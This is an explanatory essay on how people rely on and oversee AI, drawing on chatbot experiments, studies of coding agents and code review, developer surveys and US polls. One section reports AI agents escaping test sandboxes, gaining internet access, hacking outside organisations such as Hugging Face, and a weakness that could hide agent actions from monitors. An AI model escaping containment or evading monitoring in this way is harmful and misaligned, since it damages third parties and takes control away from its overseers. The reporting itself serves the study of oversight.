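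In one of the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across the experiments and groups with no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given the AI's wrong answer where they would otherwise have answered or guessed correctly. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

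The researchers then offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". In Study 3 they reminded participants of this before every question. Study 4 was the same except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
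| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people consult the AI less (in Study 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3), but they still did far worse than people without AI. The rates in the table imply that paid participants in Study 3 lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions if they had AI and about 3 cents if they didn't.

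Participants would have done better to decline nearly every question, but answering was sensible given what they believed. In Study 2, people who had AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. If that means they saw about a 73.5% chance of being right, they expected to gain nearly 5 cents by answering each question and nothing by declining. Their mistake was to believe that the AI could correctly answer questions about turtles and hairstyles in films.

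Even that belief was more reasonable than it looks, because the researchers never told participants which model they were using. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but often answered the others correctly. Anyone used to such models would have expected better answers than Step 3.5 Flash gave. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people's admissions of ignorance fall by as much when the AI is usually right.

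The marking may also have widened the difference in accuracy. Monica drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but the list of acceptable answers includes "a car". A participant who guessed vaguely could therefore score a point, while one who copied the AI's more specific "Fiat 500" presumably could not.

Marcoccia and colleagues note that people given advice normally move only about a third of the way towards it, much as Logg and colleagues found with advice from algorithms. The contrast with chatbots may arise partly because Logg's participants had to write down their own estimate before they saw any advice. People with a chatbot can ask it before they have thought about the question, so they may have no first answer to defend.

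### Delegation or abdication

A single accepted answer doesn't show whether a person delegated sensibly or gave up her own judgment. Someone who delegates sensibly has some reason to think the system is reliable, and would rely on it less if it started to fail and check more when a mistake would do more harm, while someone who has given up her judgment would keep relying on it as before.

By this standard, the participants in both sets of experiments had not entirely abdicated, because they rejected more bad advice when they had money at stake and, in Shaw and Nave's third study, feedback as well. But they still accepted a great deal of bad advice. How much less they should have relied on the chatbot depends on what they believed at the start. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 95% chance that the chatbot is right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is right only half the time.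 If its first answer turns out to be wrong, she should now think there is about a 72% chance that it is right only half the time. If she got feedback and still accepted a third wrong answer as readily as the first, it would be hard to defend her behavior as delegation.

In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot was right about half the time for everyone. A stronger test would give different people chatbots that are right 60%, 90% and 99% of the time, tell some of them the figure, and let them pay to check an answer. People who delegate sensibly would pay for fewer checks on the better chatbots, and for more when the stakes rose. Gegoff and colleagues came closer to this test in their study of unmanned vehicles, where people accepted more bad advice from the more reliable program. Telling people a system's record can also backfire, since participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies abandoned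 a better model after seeing its mistakes.

People can also get worse results by judging each piece of advice than by accepting all of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed good advice or rejected bad advice in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how much information came with it. Following every recommendation would have given 75%, so an employer who looked only at results would prefer someone who did that. When participants rejected the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Extra information made them follow the advice more often, but didn't make them better at recognizing when it was wrong.

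Planted mistakes may also mislead people more than the ones an AI makes by itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on a set of low-confidence questions, one kind of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI had answered correctly and made no significant difference when it had answered wrongly. The paper treats this as a sign of overreliance, but the assistance did no measurable harm on the questions the AI got wrong, possibly because people would have failed many of them anyway. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, by contrast, gave wrong answers on puzzles chosen at random, including many that the participants could have solved.

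Outside the laboratory, people can look things up, but neither team measured whether they do. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had access to AI, and did worse. This comes closer to showing reduced oversight than a count of accepted answers does. The students with the rigged calculator also rarely checked, but a wrong sum is easier to spot than a wrong statement about a drug.

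Warning people about AI may change their opinion of it without changing their behavior. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements on their reasoning. People can therefore truthfully tell a pollster that they distrust information from AI and still accept its answers.

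In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. These self-reports can't show whether the effort they saved would have caught any mistakes. For example, an accountant might report thinking less after they stopped rereading routine emails or after they stopped checking the figures.

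### Personal decisions in ordinary conversations

People also ask chatbots questions that have no established correct answer, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

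They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. An example of the last is someone short of time who asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, then sends it even though it doesn't express her view. The researchers called the possibility of such harm "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom see what happened after a conversation. They also searched for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say he regretted a message.

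The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the rate of severe cases for each type. The last column shows how often Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

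Milder forms were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development.

In the worst cases, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and seemed to send the chatbot's text word for word. Some asked the chatbot to judge a partner's character and accepted its answer without argument. A few later said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Users seldom pushed back, and they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. This could mean that people like being told what to do, or that the advice was good.

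Sharma and colleagues didn't count deference alone as disempowerment. They point out that children reasonably defer to parents, and that people reasonably treat doctors as authorities. A man who asks a chatbot to word an apology, reads it and finds that it says what he meant has lost nothing. Because deference alone didn't count, the study can't show how much people check a chatbot's work in general. A programmer who installs code without reading it may have given up their own judgment, but technical help normally falls outside the definitions, so the low rate of disempowerment in software development isn't evidence that programmers are vigilant.

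The true rates could be higher or lower than reported. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and didn't tell Claude. They think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. But severe cases are so rare that even small classification errors could inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, that would produce most of the reported cases. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this is weak evidence that it can distinguish severe cases from moderate ones.

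### Do people defer more over time?

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed the same people through several sessions with a chatbot. Whether or not the chatbot was personalised, they came to see it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and told it more about themselves. Their attitude grew warmer with use, much as the Volvo drivers' caution faded, but a person can think more highly of an adviser and still check what it says.

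Sharma and colleagues come closest to providing a record across generations of models. In conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had submitted feedback, they found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. We would expect this pattern if people defer more to better models.

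The same pattern would also appear if different people had begun to leave feedback, or if the same people had started asking Claude about their marriages as well as their spreadsheets. Sharma and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention changes in who gives feedback and in how much users trust AI as possible causes. To separate these explanations, researchers could give similar people the same problems to work on with an older and a newer model, without telling them which was which, and record how often they checked the answers.

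## AI agents that write software and carry out tasks

A person can decide not to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an AI agent acts by itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents.

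Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the shop's code, edits a file, runs the tests and edits again, perhaps through dozens of steps. The programmer could approve each action in advance. That lets her stop a mistake before it does damage, but she has to stay at the screen throughout. She could instead review only the finished change, which takes one decision but comes too late if the agent has already deleted customer records. Or she could let the agent run and interrupt it when it goes wrong, which works only if she is watching and understands what she sees.

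### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, unless the user turns this off. Anthropic studied users who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

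More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude. New users can refuse a bad action when Claude asks for approval, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If they had simply become complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less.

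The approvals they gave up may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day without reading loses little oversight by turning the requests off. We also can't assume that new users were vigilant just because they approved each action by hand.

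Interruptions are a better sign of attention, but people interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone. If this mix was the same at every level of experience, users interrupted to give context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns at first and 2.9% later.

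Users could also have stepped in less often overall. Suppose that in 100 turns, a new user refuses 6 actions and interrupts 5 times, while an experienced user with automatic approval refuses none and interrupts 9 times. The experienced user steps in 9 times rather than 11, even though interruptions nearly double. Whether this happened depends on how often new users refused an action.

The two trends may not describe the same people. Some experienced users may approve everything without looking, while others watch closely and interrupt often. People who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day since signing up. They may have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten sessions.

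Anthropic mentions two other explanations in a footnote: experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Anthropic also says that software is unusually easy to test, so the same change might happen more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The Decoder read the same figures less favourably, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. That matters little for a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes three months earlier. Bainbridge held that people can keep an effective watch for only half an hour, so interruption is probably least reliable on the longest runs.

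Claude can also stop to ask the user questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

Anthropic was measuring its own product and has an interest in finding that people keep control after they stop approving each action. It used the results to argue against rules that would require such approval. Claude models classified the tasks and the reasons for interruptions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves. Automatic approvals and interruptions are easier to count, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

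Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because Claude needed less help. The study supports the claim that many experienced users still pay some attention, but it doesn't show that they catch as many mistakes as they would by approving each action. Researchers could test this by planting known mistakes in agents' work and comparing how many are caught by users who approve each action and by those who don't.

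### Reviewing twice as much code

Many programmers also check an agent's work after it has finished. In most software teams, a programmer proposes a change to the shared code in a "pull request". A colleague reads the change and comments on it or approves it, and then someone merges it.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

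Some of the increase may not have come from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers only with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company also introduced AI programs that review code.

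| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. By the rates in the table, people reviewed about 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

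Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI's work more than people's. In their study, He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, wrote about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer to merge them after the first human review. The main problem seems to have been that there was too much to review.

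Late in the study, the company also began letting AI review and approve some changes without a person. The organisers of the Swedish breast screening trial also deliberately reduced human checking, but they measured what was missed as a result. A software company could similarly measure what AI review misses by having people review a random sample of the changes AI had approved.

### What merge and revert rates show

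He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a weak measure of how well people review, because it can be high either when reviewers approve everything without looking or when careful reviewers find nothing wrong.

The revert rate is more informative. A revert undoes a merged change, and reverts made up about the same share of pull requests as before. If reviewers had let through many changes that immediately broke the company's product, this share should have risen. But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. The revert rate therefore doesn't capture security flaws that nobody has exploited yet or code that next year's programmers can't understand.

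The revert rate can also stay the same while reviewers get worse. Suppose 6 in every 100 changes used to be faulty, and reviewers caught 5 of them. Now AI helps write the code and only 3 in 100 are faulty, but reviewers catch 2. One faulty change in 100 still gets through, but the share of faults that reviewers catch has fallen from 83% to 67%.

The rise in bug fixes is similarly hard to interpret. He and colleagues estimated that bug fixes per developer had risen to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

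### Other software projects

The company was keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on it, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the submitter reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so much of it may come from a few people who submit many pull requests.

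Among people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference predated the agents.

AI-written code may get either no human review or more than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and another in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. Both findings could hold if reviewers skip some changes and argue at length over others.

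People may also skip reviewing the wrong changes. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most changes made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who were not responsible for the code they were changing got these AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Reviewers would normally want to look harder at changes from people who know the code less well.

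As AI takes over more code review, people can check its reviews instead of doing their own. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. This protects them from false alarms, but they still have to read the code themselves to find what the AI missed.

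### What developers say about trust

Developers have used AI more each year while remaining wary of it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them annually. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share with a favourable view of these tools fell from 72% to 60% between 2024 and 2025.

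Trust in the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33% over the same year, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 46% of respondents said they distrusted it. Some of the fall may be due to a neutral answer option that Stack Overflow says it added that year.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87%, but Stack Overflow had changed the question to let people choose the conditions under which they trust AI.

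| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. Someone who distrusted its accuracy in 2025 could have said in 2026 that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output, without having changed her mind. The share with a favourable view of AI tools is easier to compare, and it was 62%, about the same as the year before.

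Use of agents has grown much faster than favourable views of them. In Stack Overflow's surveys, 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that 90% of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly by mid-2026, according to ITmedia's *68% use them every day* (2026). The difference between these figures shows how much the results depend on whom a survey reaches. Our World in Data points out that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's survey, so they aren't a random sample of developers.

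Developers seem to be more careful where mistakes would reach customers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern.

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard", according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Scepticism is a safeguard only if developers also check the AI's work. A developer who trusts AI only when she can easily verify its work may still approve most of her 20 waiting pull requests without comment. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while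 the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

An ordinary company's coding agent mostly puts that company's own software at risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

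OpenAI used the model that drove the attack only for research and did not plan to release it. OpenAI had begun training it and several others in May and June with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had not given agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other, but the agents found ways to get both.

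In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during security tests that the company had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

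OpenAI's new safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

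### What OpenAI changed before it resumed

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI had also found unauthorised activity by its agents in a review that began after the July breach, and had told more than 100 organisations about it.

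OpenAI tested the new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and they succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had set up incorrectly. The company fixed these weaknesses and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said its tests had not found an easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

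People could hardly approve every action of so many agents, so this kind of oversight relies mainly on limits and monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But OpenAI also needed AI agents to find the weaknesses, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that people will need more AI to oversee AI.

Outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

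### Capability, visible failure and competition

OpenAI gave both its models' growing capability and recent events as reasons for the August pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. The breach and the evidence came so close together that we can't tell whether either alone would have led to the pause.

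The order of events suggests that visible failures mattered a lot. OpenAI had restricted its agents before July, so it already saw some risk, but it paused only after they had broken into other companies' systems. It paused again after another escape in September. This roughly fits Schubert's view that people tighten control once they can see the danger.

Capability still played a part, because only a capable agent can break out. If a weaker model tries and fails, there may be no incident to notice. Tests can reveal such behaviour earlier. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, apparently in response to a failure in the company's own tests.

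The effect of competition is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues would expect it to make companies resume work soon after a scare. OpenAI's pauses were short, and in August it kept working on products for customers. But it may have resumed quickly because it had finished the repairs. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, since it gave up a new product it could have sold. This counts against the idea that competition always overrides caution, though the company still had other models to sell.

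OpenAI also doesn't bear all the harm from its agents' mistakes. Hugging Face and the other organisations the agents reached had to deal with some of it, so OpenAI's own losses may justify less checking than the total harm does. In September OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Under that commitment, OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough, while its rivals continue to train their own models.

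## National opinion and demands for oversight, 2021 to 2026

Most Americans don't want AI companies to be the only judges of whether their systems are safe. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for the companies. National pollsters record attitudes like this, and some also ask how much people use AI, which is a rough measure of reliance. They seldom ask whether people check what AI tells them.

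### Concern jumped once while use kept growing

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table shows their answers (McClain and Park) alongside the share of adults who said they used ChatGPT (Gottfried and colleagues).

| Year | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
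|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

The 2021 question was slightly different. It began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Concern was almost the same a year later, so the wording probably doesn't explain the 14-point jump that followed. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 seems a likelier cause.

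The share of adults using ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, though Pew changed that question too in 2026. Overall concern has hardly moved, but it rose among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, and fell among those aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026.

Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, so young people have grown more worried about something many of them use. Still, in a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to be bad for society, compared with 47% of all adults. As with driverless taxis, this may be because trying AI reassures people or because worried people avoid it.

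Concern fell and then rose in another series, in which Bentley University and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The latest survey reached 3,270 adults in May. The apparent trend depends on the starting year, since the sharp rise after 2025 only returned the share to about its 2023 level.

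In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 adults reached by telephone for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Much of this rise may have come from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more good than harm fell less, from 38% to 34%.

Quinnipiac's figure for March is 16 points higher than Gallup's for May, a bigger difference than either pollster found between years. The main reason is probably that Gallup offers a middle answer, which 52% chose. Gallup also asks about society in general, and Quinnipiac about people's own lives. When Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, 80% said they were concerned and 35% excited (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*), so at least 15% said they were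 both.

Roser compared five American surveys of randomly selected participants and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the question.

### More use without more trust

Quinnipiac also asks how often people think they can trust AI-generated information. The share answering most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026, while the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. So by March 2026, at least 30% of adults had used AI for research but did not think they could trust its information most of the time.

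Those people may be checking the answers, or they may be using AI only where a mistake wouldn't matter. We can't tell which from Quinnipiac's questions. One of the few surveys that covered checking is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About two thirds of the employees who used AI at work admitted relying on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and more than half said it had led them to make mistakes. The figures don't show how often this happened, but they suggest that low trust in AI is compatible with a lot of unchecked use, as the experiments with chatbots also found.

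Many Americans worry that people will defer too much to AI. In October 2026, 62% of them, and 67% of those under 50, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer say they hand over important decisions to AI themselves. In an AP-NORC polling centre survey of 2,140 adults, reported in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the coming election, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for.

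### Few people think AI is better than they are

A pollster studying how people respond when AI surpasses them would first need to establish that they think it has. Gallup comes closest to this by asking whether AI does particular tasks worse than people, about as well, or better.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI was worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. The share who said AI did these tasks "about as well" rose by nearly as much. The share who thought AI better hardly changed, except for helping students with homework or studying, where it rose from 26% to 29%. Opinion of AI did not improve on recommending whom to hire. Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years.

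Most polls therefore don't measure attitudes toward AI that the public believes is better than people. Americans who tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI usually think it drives and advises no better than a person does. Their concern could grow or fade if they came to think it was better.

Public worry about AI could fade as systems improve, because some of it is about their mistakes. Someone who thinks a chatbot gives poor medical advice may want hospitals to keep it away from patients, then change their mind when the advice gets better. But a worker who fears AI is good enough to take her job would worry more as it improved. Both would tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A system has to be quite capable to do either,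 so a good part of the public's worry seems to be about AI's abilities rather than its mistakes.

Public beliefs about AI performance can also lag well behind the evidence. Waymo's published crash figures compare favourably with those of human drivers, yet few Americans think AI drives better than people. The public may be judging self-driving cars in general rather than one company's taxis, and most people have never ridden in one.

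Quinnipiac's question about medical scans is a rare exception, since nearly everyone wanted a human involved even if the AI were more accurate. But people imagining this in a telephone interview might answer differently after years of watching a machine do better. Gallup could learn more by repeatedly asking the same people how well AI does a task and how closely someone should supervise it, as their opinions of its performance change.

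### Jobs, companies and politics

From 2023 to 2026, AI went from answering questions to running long software tasks by itself. Over the same period, concern about AI stayed flat in Pew's series and fell and then recovered in Gallup's, so it did not simply follow capability. People can only react to progress they notice, though, and ChatGPT may have been the one advance that nearly everyone noticed. Still, 51% of respondents told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

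Expected job losses fit the recent rise better. The share of Americans who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose in all three series:

- from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 at Pew, which asks about the next 20 years;
- from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026 at Gallup, which asks about the next ten;
- from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 at Quinnipiac, which gives no period.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Gallup found that both kinds of pessimism grew among adults under 30 between 2025 and 2026. The share who said AI would reduce jobs rose by 13 points, and the share who thought it did more harm than good rose by 11.

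Adults aged 50 to 64 do not fit this explanation well. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of them who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%, but the share concerned about AI fell from 56% to 47%. Some of them will have retired before the job losses they predict. Most people also expect the losses to fall on others, since only 30% of workers told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21%. The link that CBS News found could also run the other way, if people who dislike AI are more willing to believe bad news about it.

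Distrust of companies is widespread, but it has changed too little to explain much of the change in concern. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Gallup's series, 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, fewer than in 2025 but more than in 2023, when slightly more people thought AI harmful. But the share telling Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that big majorities thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain more power and to replace workers.

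Party politics affects whom people trust to control AI more than whether they worry about it. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the shares were 61% and 74%. AI became more capable over this period, but confidence rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats.

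The parties are closer on general concern about AI, which 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans expressed in Pew's June survey. Fear that AI will end humanity has become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Conservatives did not become more worried over those three years, even though AI advanced.

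### Before and after the incidents of July 2026

If Schubert's account is right, public worry should have increased after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the danger had become visible. Pew and Gallup had already finished their surveys for the year. Quinnipiac and the polling firm Ipsos, working for Reuters, repeated four questions after the break-in that help test this.

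| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
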